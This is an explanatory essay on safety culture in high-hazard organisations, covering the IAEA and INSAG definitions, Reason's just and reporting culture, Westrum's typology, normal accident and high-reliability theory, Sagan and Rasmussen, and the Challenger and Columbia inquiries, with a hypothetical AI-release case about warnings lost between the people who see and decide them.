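# Safety culture in AI organisations: lessons from aerospace, nuclear power and financial services

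## What safety culture means

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determines how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost or speed. Nuclear engineers brought the term into wide use in the late 1980s, and railways, airlines, hospitals and oil companies later adopted it. Bank supervisors use a similar concept, risk culture. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to companies that build artificial intelligence. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the technology sector already has the preconditions for disaster familiar from older industries, including permanent rush work and cultures of "no bad news". They expect people in the sector to recognise these conditions but do not measure them, so their argument justifies further study but does not settle the question.

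### From Chernobyl to a definition

The phrase "safety culture" dates from the international review of the explosion that destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. That August, more than 500 experts met in Vienna to hear Soviet engineers explain how operators had broken the plant's rules during a test, on a reactor whose design made their errors worse. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG concluded that formal procedures were not enough and that plants also needed a "nuclear safety culture", a process of reinforcement to go with ordinary discipline. In a 1992 report for the IAEA, it revised its conclusions about the causes but still called for a safety culture "at all levels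 and in all the organizations concerned".

The term "safety culture" came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. In the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4, the agency's director general conceded that the meaning had remained open to interpretation and that guidance on how to assess safety culture was lacking. INSAG-4 defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

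In INSAG's definition, "characteristics and attitudes" covers an organisation's structure, such as reporting lines and training budgets, as well as whether its people care about safety. "Organizations and individuals" divides the job between managers, who build the framework, and staff at every level, who have to respond to it with a questioning attitude, careful work and open communication. "Overriding priority" means that safety can take precedence over production targets and project schedules, and INSAG expected operators to put this in a written policy. The reference to significance means that attention should be proportionate. A cracked coolant pipe and a loose handrail are both safety issues, but the pipe warrants more attention.

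By 2016 the agency had widened the wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, the version in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). Other industries prefer other wordings. In *What is safety culture?*, Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and finds that none is universal.

That slogan leaves out whether the habits promote safety. The Victorian navy had strong habits, but some made its ships less safe. In *Achieving a safe culture*, James Reason (1998) describes how British warship crews, with no major war to fight and no more sails to mend, competed to have the shiniest ship, which won captains promotion. Sailors took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out.

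Reason (1997), a British psychologist whose work shaped much of the field, also criticises INSAG's definition. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, he calls it a "motherhood" statement, one that names an ideal without the means of reaching it. This criticism is fairer to the definition than to the IAEA report as a whole. INSAG expected every manager who read the report to answer "this is what we do already", so it filled an appendix with questions that such a manager might struggle to answer. One question is whether anybody can name a case in which attitude to safety helped to decide a promotion.

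### Climate, risk culture and procedures

Safety climate is employees' view, as reported in surveys, of how much priority safety gets where they work. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the measure in 1980, with a 40-item questionnaire for workers at 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Griffin and Curcuruto, in their review of the field, quote his definition of climate as a "molar and unified set of cognitions" about safety, meaning workers' overall picture of it. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found meaningful differences between work groups within a single organisation, so a company-wide average may describe none of its teams well.

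Suppose a refinery's director gives a moving speech about safety in March, and survey scores rise in April. In May the director lets a unit restart with a faulty alarm because customers are waiting. The safety climate has improved, but the decision to restart the unit is better evidence about the safety culture.

Risk culture, the financial sector's counterpart to safety culture, consists of shared norms about taking, reporting and limiting risk. A reactor operator gains nothing from an extra chance of a leak, but a bank makes its money from risk, so it needs its staff to take the right kinds of risk within limits. Companies outside finance may also encourage risk-taking for the sake of innovation, a pattern that *The Microfoundations of Organizational Risk* covers alongside attitudes to safety. Reason describes how, just before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens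 of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. They could have chased the missing money without opposing trading. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not making the books the highest priority, "but there was always something else more pressing".

Safety culture is also distinct from written procedures. Many companies run a safety management system, a documented cycle of finding hazards, rating them, controlling them and checking the controls. Hudson argues in *Safety Management and Safety Culture* that even a thorough system cannot guarantee sustained safe performance without a culture that supports it. INSAG likewise considered good practices insufficient if staff apply them mechanically. Another question in the IAEA's appendix is what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake. Operators at two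 plants with the same procedures might respond differently, one carrying out the step and signing for it, the other stopping to call the supervisor.

This leaves open whether anyone can change a culture on purpose. Managers and consultants tend to treat culture as something an organisation has, which new practices can alter, while academics more often treat it as something an organisation is, which emerges from the beliefs of everybody in it. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, add that the academics' bottom-up view leaves room for subcultures, and that most organisations show elements of both views. Reason mostly sides with the managers, arguing that it is almost impossible to talk adults out of their values, that practices are easier to change, and that people who act differently come to think differently. The argument depends heavily on this last claim, which Reason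 mostly asserts rather than demonstrates.

### Reason's four components

When accidents are rare, people stop fearing them. Reason's remedy is to give the people who manage and operate a system a steady supply of data on incidents, near misses and the system's condition. Reason calls this an informed culture and treats it as more or less the same as a safety culture. It has four components.

In a reporting culture, people are willing to report errors and near misses, including their own. Reluctance to report is reasonable, because reports are extra work, management may ignore them, and the reporter or a colleague may get into trouble.

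A just culture addresses employees' fear of getting into trouble for reporting errors. It requires a shared understanding of "where the line should be drawn between blameless and blameworthy actions" (Reason, 2000, *Human error*). Employees will soon stop reporting errors if the company punishes every one, but if it forgives everything, including sabotage and drunkenness, they will find that absurd.

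To decide whether an unsafe act deserves blame, Reason first asks whether the person intended the harm, had taken alcohol or drugs, or was knowingly breaking a safety procedure, and if so, whether that procedure was available, workable and correct. He then applies Neil Johnston's substitution test, asking whether someone else with comparable training and experience, seeing events as they unfolded, would probably have done the same. If so, blame serves no useful purpose. If not, investigators still have to ask whether poor training or selection explains the error. Reason gives the example of the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. The technician fails the substitution test because a properly trained person would have done the job better. Reason still considers the error largely blameless, since the technician was mostly self-taught and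 the railway had provided neither adequate training nor adequate supervision.

Reason guesses from experience that at least 90 per cent of unsafe acts are blameless by this standard. INSAG had reached a similar position in 1991, saying that managers should discipline gross negligence and repeated failings, but never in a way that encourages people to hide their mistakes.

In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, and then returns to the normal hierarchy. Reason draws this idea from studies of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions from the information they have and then make the necessary changes. Reason thinks observing, analysing and planning are fairly easy but acting is hard, and cites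 the Barings remark about more pressing things as typical of the failure to act.

An organisation that has all the components of a safety culture does not necessarily have a safety culture. Reason warns that anyone who is convinced their organisation has a good one is almost certainly mistaken.

### Westrum's three types

Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, sorts organisations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. He argues that staff learn what their leaders care about and behave accordingly. Leaders who care most about their own power produce a pathological organisation, those who care about rules and departmental territory produce a bureaucratic one, and those who care about the mission produce a generative one. The table follows Geraghty's version in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*.

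| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bring bad news | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared |
| Contact between departments | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Response to failure | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
| New ideas | Crushed | A source of problems | Put into practice |

The bureaucratic column deserves the closest look because a company can fit its description while believing that all is well. Engineers there can report a worry without being threatened, but their form goes to the right department and nothing happens. "Justice" in that column is also narrower than Reason's just culture. The bureaucratic organisation works out who broke which rule and closes the case, whereas Reason wants fair treatment because it keeps the information coming.

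Software companies use the scheme as well. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, guidance from a research programme on software teams, includes Westrum's criteria for good information, which should answer a question the receiver has, arrive on time and come in a form the receiver can use. Westrum has many case studies that link generative organisations with safety but far fewer systematic tests, and has said that more research is needed before anyone treats the link as settled.

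### From a concern to a decision

Both schemes come down to whether bad news travels and what people do when it arrives. An observer can check that in five steps:

1. Someone notices a hazard.
2. That person reports it.
3. The report reaches somebody with the authority to act.
4. The decision changes.
5. Nobody punishes the person who reported it.

The IAEA's appendix already contains questions about most of this chain. INSAG asked whether junior staff can take a concern straight to the plant manager and know that they can, and what appeal route a researcher has when the first notification has no effect. It also asked whether managers can name changes that resulted from safety reviews, and whether people who pass on concerns are rewarded and publicly recognised.

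A hypothetical case shows how safety checks can fail. A company plans to release an AI model on Friday. The model passed its safety tests, but the company ran them on a version from before the last round of training, which changed how the model answers dangerous requests. The test logs include the version numbers.

The break can come at the start. The test engineer has two other launches that week, sees a green tick on the summary page and never opens the logs. Nobody has hidden anything, but the engineer has nothing to report without having read the logs.

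Or the engineer opens the logs and sees the mismatch but says nothing, because colleagues still joke about the last person who delayed a launch and the engineer assumes someone senior has checked.

Perhaps the engineer files a report after all. It goes to a manager, who has to condense a dozen items for Thursday's meeting and lists this one as "minor test housekeeping". The executive who could postpone the release reads the list and has no reason to ask about that item.

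In a better-run company, the executive gets the full report, thanks the engineer warmly, and orders new tests for the week after the launch. Everyone involved would probably say that the company listens to concerns, even though the model still goes out on Friday, before the tests are run.

Now suppose the executive does postpone the release. The new tests find a serious fault and the team fixes it. Six months later the engineer's appraisal mentions "difficulty working to deadlines", and someone else gets the next launch. Postponing was the right decision and this release was safe, so the damage only appears the next time a colleague sees something in a log file and considers whether to report it. O'Leary and Chappell, who helped to run aviation reporting schemes and whom Reason quotes at length, thought a single case like this could stop the flow of useful reports.

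The fourth step is hard to judge from a single refusal. Many concerns turn out to be mistaken, and an executive who looks into one properly and goes ahead anyway may be right. If staff have raised two hundred concerns and none has ever delayed anything, that is much harder to explain this way.

### Culture as a label after the fact

Some talk of safety culture is circular. After an accident, investigators find warnings that nobody heeded, conclude that the organisation's culture was poor, and then use the poor culture to explain the accident. This reasoning leaves out organisations that ignored just as many warnings but avoided an accident by luck. Kroll and colleagues are open to this objection when they argue that people knew of the hazards before Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because all their examples are disasters.

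A similar criticism applies to Reason. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. Airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards, so Reason attributes most of the difference to safety culture, while granting that national and company resources also matter. But Reason doesn't measure culture at any of those airlines, and infers its role because the other explanations seem too small to account for the difference.

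The five steps help because an observer with access can check them before anything goes wrong. The observer can count the concerns that staff raised last year, trace how far each one got, list the launches or restarts that somebody postponed as a result, and find out where the reporters work now. A company that does well on all of this may still have an accident from a hazard that nobody could have spotted, and investigators would then have no grounds for blaming a culture of silence. If many reports stopped at middle management, the company already has a poor culture, even if it has never had an accident. The counts can mislead because a rise in reports may mean more hazards or more candour, so the observer also has to read the reports to see whether they describe new problems or old ones that people had been keeping to themselves.

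## Theories of why some organisations avoid disaster

Researchers disagree about how much a good safety culture can achieve when the technology itself is dangerous. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are, a view that became known as normal accident theory. If he is right, the only way to rule out the worst accidents in some industries is to redesign the technology or give it up. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, then studied organisations that seemed to run such systems with hardly any accidents. Its explanation of how they did so became known as high-reliability theory.

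### Complexity and coupling

Perrow started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow explains in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong.

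Perrow calls this a system accident, or a "normal accident". Normal accidents may be very rare, but the system's design makes them possible. Perrow thinks they happen in systems with two properties.

The first is interactive complexity, which means that failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line isn't, even if it has thousands of parts, because the parts affect one another in a simple sequence.

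The second property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so a failure can spread before anyone stops it. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled.

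It is hard to decide who should be in charge of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling favours central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity is a reason to leave decisions to the operators, who are close enough to make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once.

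Adding safety devices may not help either. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. Dulac, Marais and Leveson agree with Perrow about redundancy but consider his conclusion too pessimistic, since engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Perrow also recommends simpler and looser designs, so the disagreement is mostly about how often engineers can achieve them at an acceptable cost.

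Perrow's theory also covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. He says Chernobyl, Bhopal, the loss of Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. He considers preventable failures far more common than system accidents, and blames many of them on production pressure, meaning the influence of schedules, costs and competition on decisions that also affect safety. So even if Perrow is right that culture can't prevent every disaster, it could still prevent most.

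### What the Berkeley group saw

The Berkeley researchers chose three main sites: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California (Roberts, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*). They mostly watched people work, because they didn't yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a ship with a young crew that turns over almost completely every forty months or so, and no manual that explains how the whole operation fits together. Each landing depends on cables that catch the aircraft and on four engines that the crew must set for its weight and speed. Up to a dozen people may listen in to check the settings. By April 1987, when the USS Enterprise made its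 250,000th such landing, its crews had made about a million individual settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong one.

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed this research into five principles. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises them and argues that organisations using AI in high-risk work should meet the same standard. The earlier carrier study describes a matching practice for each principle.

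1. Preoccupation with failure: people look for faults they haven't yet found, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder. They "assume that each day will be a bad day", in the words of Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*. During landings the crew talk constantly over several channels, and experienced listeners react at once to anything that doesn't fit the routine.
2. Reluctance to simplify: people look for more than one explanation of what they see. On a carrier, young officers arrive with new ideas and long-serving chief petty officers defend the old ways, so even standard procedures get regular scrutiny.
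3. Sensitivity to operations: somebody always knows what the system is doing at that moment. In the carrier's combat centre, several people are "just watching" their colleagues' work.
4. Commitment to resilience: teams practise dealing with surprises. Most of the officers, and many senior enlisted sailors, know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency.
5. Deference to expertise, which Dietterich lists as "under-specification of structures": decisions go to the people who know most about the problem. Officers from different units plan the next day's flights by arguing with one another, and rarely need a superior to settle the matter.

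The fifth principle is the source of Reason's "flexible culture". A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, which the crew follow much of the time. But events on the flight deck can happen too fast to wait for orders, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has stop authority, the recognised power to halt an operation on safety grounds, and a duty to use it. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

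Roberts describes the same shift at all three sites: when work becomes hectic or dangerous, authority moves from rank to expertise. Managers keep watching but step in only when they see something about to go wrong. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the organisation can switch between central and local control. Switching works only if people recognise when to do it, which is hardest in the confusing accidents Perrow had in mind.

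This takes a lot of practice. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training period the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using archives on US nuclear weapons that the book's publisher describes as formerly classified. The high-reliability column below draws on Sagan's list of the theory's claims, which *High reliability organizations* (2019) reproduces. The other column combines Perrow's views with Sagan's additions.

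| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems | Good organisation can almost eliminate them | Rare, but inevitable in the long run |
| Backups | Make the whole system more reliable | Add complexity and can cause accidents |
| Local authority | Lets people close to a danger respond quickly | Conflicts with the central control that tight coupling requires |
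| Past accidents and near misses | Organisations learn from them | Group interests often get in the way of learning |

Sagan chose a case that should have favoured high-reliability theory. Everyone involved wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, money was plentiful, and the military could train and discipline its people more strictly than any company could. If these organisations still came close to disaster, ordinary ones were unlikely to do better.

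Sagan found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. That set off alarms elsewhere, and an air base in Wisconsin sounded the wrong one, which meant that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another case from Sagan's book. An Atlas missile was ready for a test at a Californian base when the crisis began, and the crew launched it during the crisis.

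Sagan was especially critical of redundancy. One of his examples, which Arms Control Wonk (2009) also discusses, is the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The air force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling nearby as an extra check that the base was still there. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If its bombs had gone off, the explosion could have looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm or rule out.

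Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents because group interests, production pressure and "macho" values came before safety. Perrow is hardly a neutral judge, and the evidence can be read differently, since none of the close calls led to a nuclear explosion. Sagan calls this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase quoted in a Hudson Institute paper's discussion of whether such incidents show that the safeguards work or that they don't.

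The bear incident supports both sides. The alarm failed in a way nobody had planned for, as Perrow would expect, but someone on the spot improvised and stopped the aircraft, which Weick and Sutcliffe might call resilience. Sagan attributes much of the good outcome in such cases to luck and individual common sense. His evidence is strong against the claim that a well-run organisation can almost eliminate serious accidents, but much weaker against the claim that good practices make them less likely.

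### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Neither theory explains much about how a careful organisation becomes careless. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be reckless. He pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is unsafe.

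People vary how they work from day to day, and two pressures influence which variations last. Management pushes for lower cost, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move work towards the limit of what is safe. A crew might take 40 minutes to check a ship before it sails. One busy day they take 35, nothing goes wrong, and 35 becomes normal. The next manager who needs to save five minutes starts from 35. Each cut is small and made for a good reason. This is close to normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the rules because it has not yet caused harm.

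Having several layers of protection can hide the drift. If one layer fails, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. The safety of one department's shortcut therefore depends on the shortcuts other departments have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had affected the ship's stability. Separately, the company had moved the ferry to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure, and docking procedures had changed. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and were very unlikely to see how their decisions would combine.

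Rasmussen concludes that if the final mistake had been prevented, something else would have triggered the accident. Wider safety margins may not help for long, because people adapt and use them up. Safety culture campaigns counteract this tendency, but only while someone keeps them going. Rasmussen has more confidence in showing people where the boundary of safe operation is and letting them practise working near it.

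The model is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from accidents. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Like verdicts on culture after a disaster, this evidence leaves out organisations that had no accident, so it's hard to know how often companies drift and then stop or turn back.

### Do the practices cause the reliability?

High-reliability research has the same problem in reverse, because the Berkeley group chose organisations that seemed reliable and didn't compare them with less reliable ones. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick cases by the outcome they want to explain. Noisy arguments during planning may make aircraft carriers safer, but ships with poor safety records might have them too.

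The Enterprise's record shows why a comparison matters. Rochlin and colleagues estimate that wrong settings with serious consequences happen about once in a million across the US fleet. At that rate, a carrier of average reliability would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million settings without one. The Enterprise's clean record is therefore no evidence that its crew did anything better than other American crews. The low rate across the fleet is more impressive, but it provides no comparison with other navies.

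Watching a reliable organisation also doesn't reveal which of its habits matter. Roberts tells an apocryphal story about a US Army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War, in which one soldier stood aside with a clenched fist whenever the gun fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the soldier was holding the horses, which the army no longer used. Roberts thinks high-reliability organisations probably also have habits that no longer serve a purpose.

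Dulac and colleagues question whether the sites were a test of Perrow's theory. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which leaves time and room to correct mistakes. The Berkeley researchers themselves wrote that staff in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. If so, the systems were neither tightly coupled nor complex in Perrow's sense, and their safety does not contradict his theory. Dulac and colleagues contrast these systems with the space shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA had not fully resolved.

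They also argue that carriers in peacetime can postpone flights, so safety hardly conflicts with other goals, and they cite the Enterprise running aground as evidence of the effect of combat. Rochlin and colleagues, however, suggest that a demanding exercise off San Diego contributed to the accident. The accident therefore looks more like a result of production pressure in peacetime, which weakens the claim that peacetime crews face no real conflict.

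The researchers' defence is partly that others had already studied failures, while the Berkeley group wanted to know how organisations that seemed likely to fail had avoided it. With no earlier research on that question to build on, close observation was a reasonable way to start. Roberts also points to criteria that Rochlin published in 1993, which are based mostly on the demands an organisation faces, such as being unable to learn by trial and error because a single error might be catastrophic. Choosing cases this way would let researchers include organisations that failed, which would avoid much of the selection problem.

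Supporters add that reliability is easily lost. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia safety foundation, says that the submarine USS Greeneville went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours", when crew members did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. Reliability may be lost that quickly, but if an organisation loses its high-reliability status whenever it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory.

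Normal accident theory is also hard to refute because Perrow never says how long an accident should take to happen, so someone who holds the theory can discount a long safe record. Perrow objected to an attempt by Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia to combine the theories, arguing that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices. They defended the attempt in *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009).

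Rochlin and colleagues suggested a better kind of test in 1987. The Soviet Union was fitting out a large new aircraft carrier. Its navy had no experience of operating such ships, and it had a more rigid hierarchy and less on-the-job training than the US Navy. They proposed tracking how long the crew took to prepare, how many aircraft it could handle and how many people were hurt. They predicted that some sailors would die while the crew learned to operate the ship.

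## What inquiries found about ignored warnings

Inquiries provide the most detailed evidence of how organisations handle warnings, because investigators can question witnesses and read internal messages. Five well-documented cases are the losses of two space shuttles, Boeing's recent accidents, a corroded nuclear reactor in Ohio and compliance failures at Australia's largest bank. In each case, people inside the organisation had seen signs of the problem long before it became public, and usually someone had reported them.

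### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and a contractor in Utah, Morton Thiokol, built them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) contains testimony from both organisations and an almost hour-by-hour chronology of the evening before the launch.

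Since December 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings in the booster joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after engineers found that a primary seal had failed on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials who approved the Challenger launch didn't know about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers.

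On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall as low as 18°F (−8°C). Cold rubber is stiff, and Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared using it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

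Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Other witnesses said Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words, but that he was objecting on procedural grounds because Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule.

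Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of soot from the coldest flight, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad. Both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

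Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to defend its view that a rocket was ready. That night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers had no such proof, and Boisjoly had said on the call that he couldn't put numbers on his concern.

The warning also didn't reach NASA's more senior shuttle managers. Reinartz and Mulloy were Level III managers, responsible for individual shuttle components. Arnold Aldrich, at Level II, ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, at Level I, was in charge of space flight. After an earlier call that evening, Reinartz's deputy thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz, who was on the same call, hadn't understood it that way. He confirmed to the commission that the decision not to tell Level II was his.

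At about 11.30 that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but apparently didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a Level III matter that his team had already resolved. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

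NASA had already called off one launch that day because of crosswinds, and it was trying to work up to 24 flights a year. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer", but Mason testified that the comments from Marshall hadn't made much difference to him. The commission's finding about motive is therefore less certain than its findings about who told whom what, which the participants mostly confirmed.

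### Did the managers break the rules?

The commission thought that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joint was hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. Many people took away the simpler story that managers under pressure had knowingly broken safety rules. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case as a possible example of misconduct but came to reject that story. She published her conclusions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses them.

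Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed the rules. Waiving a constraint was a recognised procedure with its own paperwork. Engineers first saw O-ring damage in 1981. They analysed it, concluded the joint still had a margin of safety, recorded their reasons and took them through the formal reviews. When the next boosters came back with similar damage, it seemed less alarming because they had seen it before. After a few years, people inside the programme regarded such damage as normal, although the original design did not allow it at all. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The deviance is visible mainly to outsiders, because each step looks reasonable to the people taking it.

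Much of the testimony fits this account. Boisjoly's main chart that evening included the engineers' own reasons for continuing to fly with damaged seals. Aldrich discovered after the accident that the booster project had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies from flight to flight. The case for delay was also weak by NASA's usual standards. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind a seal, which made it harder to blame the cold.

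Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the last few hours. Mulloy may be right that no rule obliged him to tell Aldrich, but he and Reinartz had just heard a contractor advise against a launch and then change its mind. They can't have thought the reversal was as routine as a lost parachute. The commission's complaint that Marshall tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally is valid whether or not anybody broke a rule.

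The disagreement matters mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. If managers broke the rules, stricter enforcement might have saved the crew, but if they followed them, NASA needed somebody from outside the programme to reassess the risks it had got used to.

### Columbia's three requests

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

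Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but the film didn't show whether the wing was damaged. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch photographs, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request them from the military. In its account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the investigation board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

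The last request came from the engineers assessing the strike. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, asked in an e-mail whether they could "beg" for help from outside agencies. He sent it to a manager in his own engineering department, not to the team running the mission. Linda Ham, who chaired that team, heard that somebody wanted images and asked several colleagues who needed them. None of them named the engineers, and she cancelled the request. Rocha then wrote a second e-mail describing the refusal as bordering on irresponsible, which he showed to a colleague but didn't send.

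Ham had also said in a meeting that no one could do much about damage during the flight. Even the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress before the final report that he didn't know whether images would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported. The board later asked NASA to study the question, and its engineers concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if managers had understood the damage early in the mission.

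NASA was on a tight schedule because it had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat the foam loss as damage to repair between missions. If they had decided that it endangered the crew, they would have had to stop flying until they fixed the problem.

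NASA initially told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that this "did not reflect reality". The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier formally has the same authority, and also sees other sailors use it. At NASA, Rocha couldn't get a photograph, a far smaller request than stopping a launch.

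The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". It found that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident, despite years of reform. As before Challenger, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act. The parallels are close, but Vaughan helped the board compare the two accidents, so the second inquiry doesn't independently confirm her theory.

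### Boeing's stated and practised safety culture

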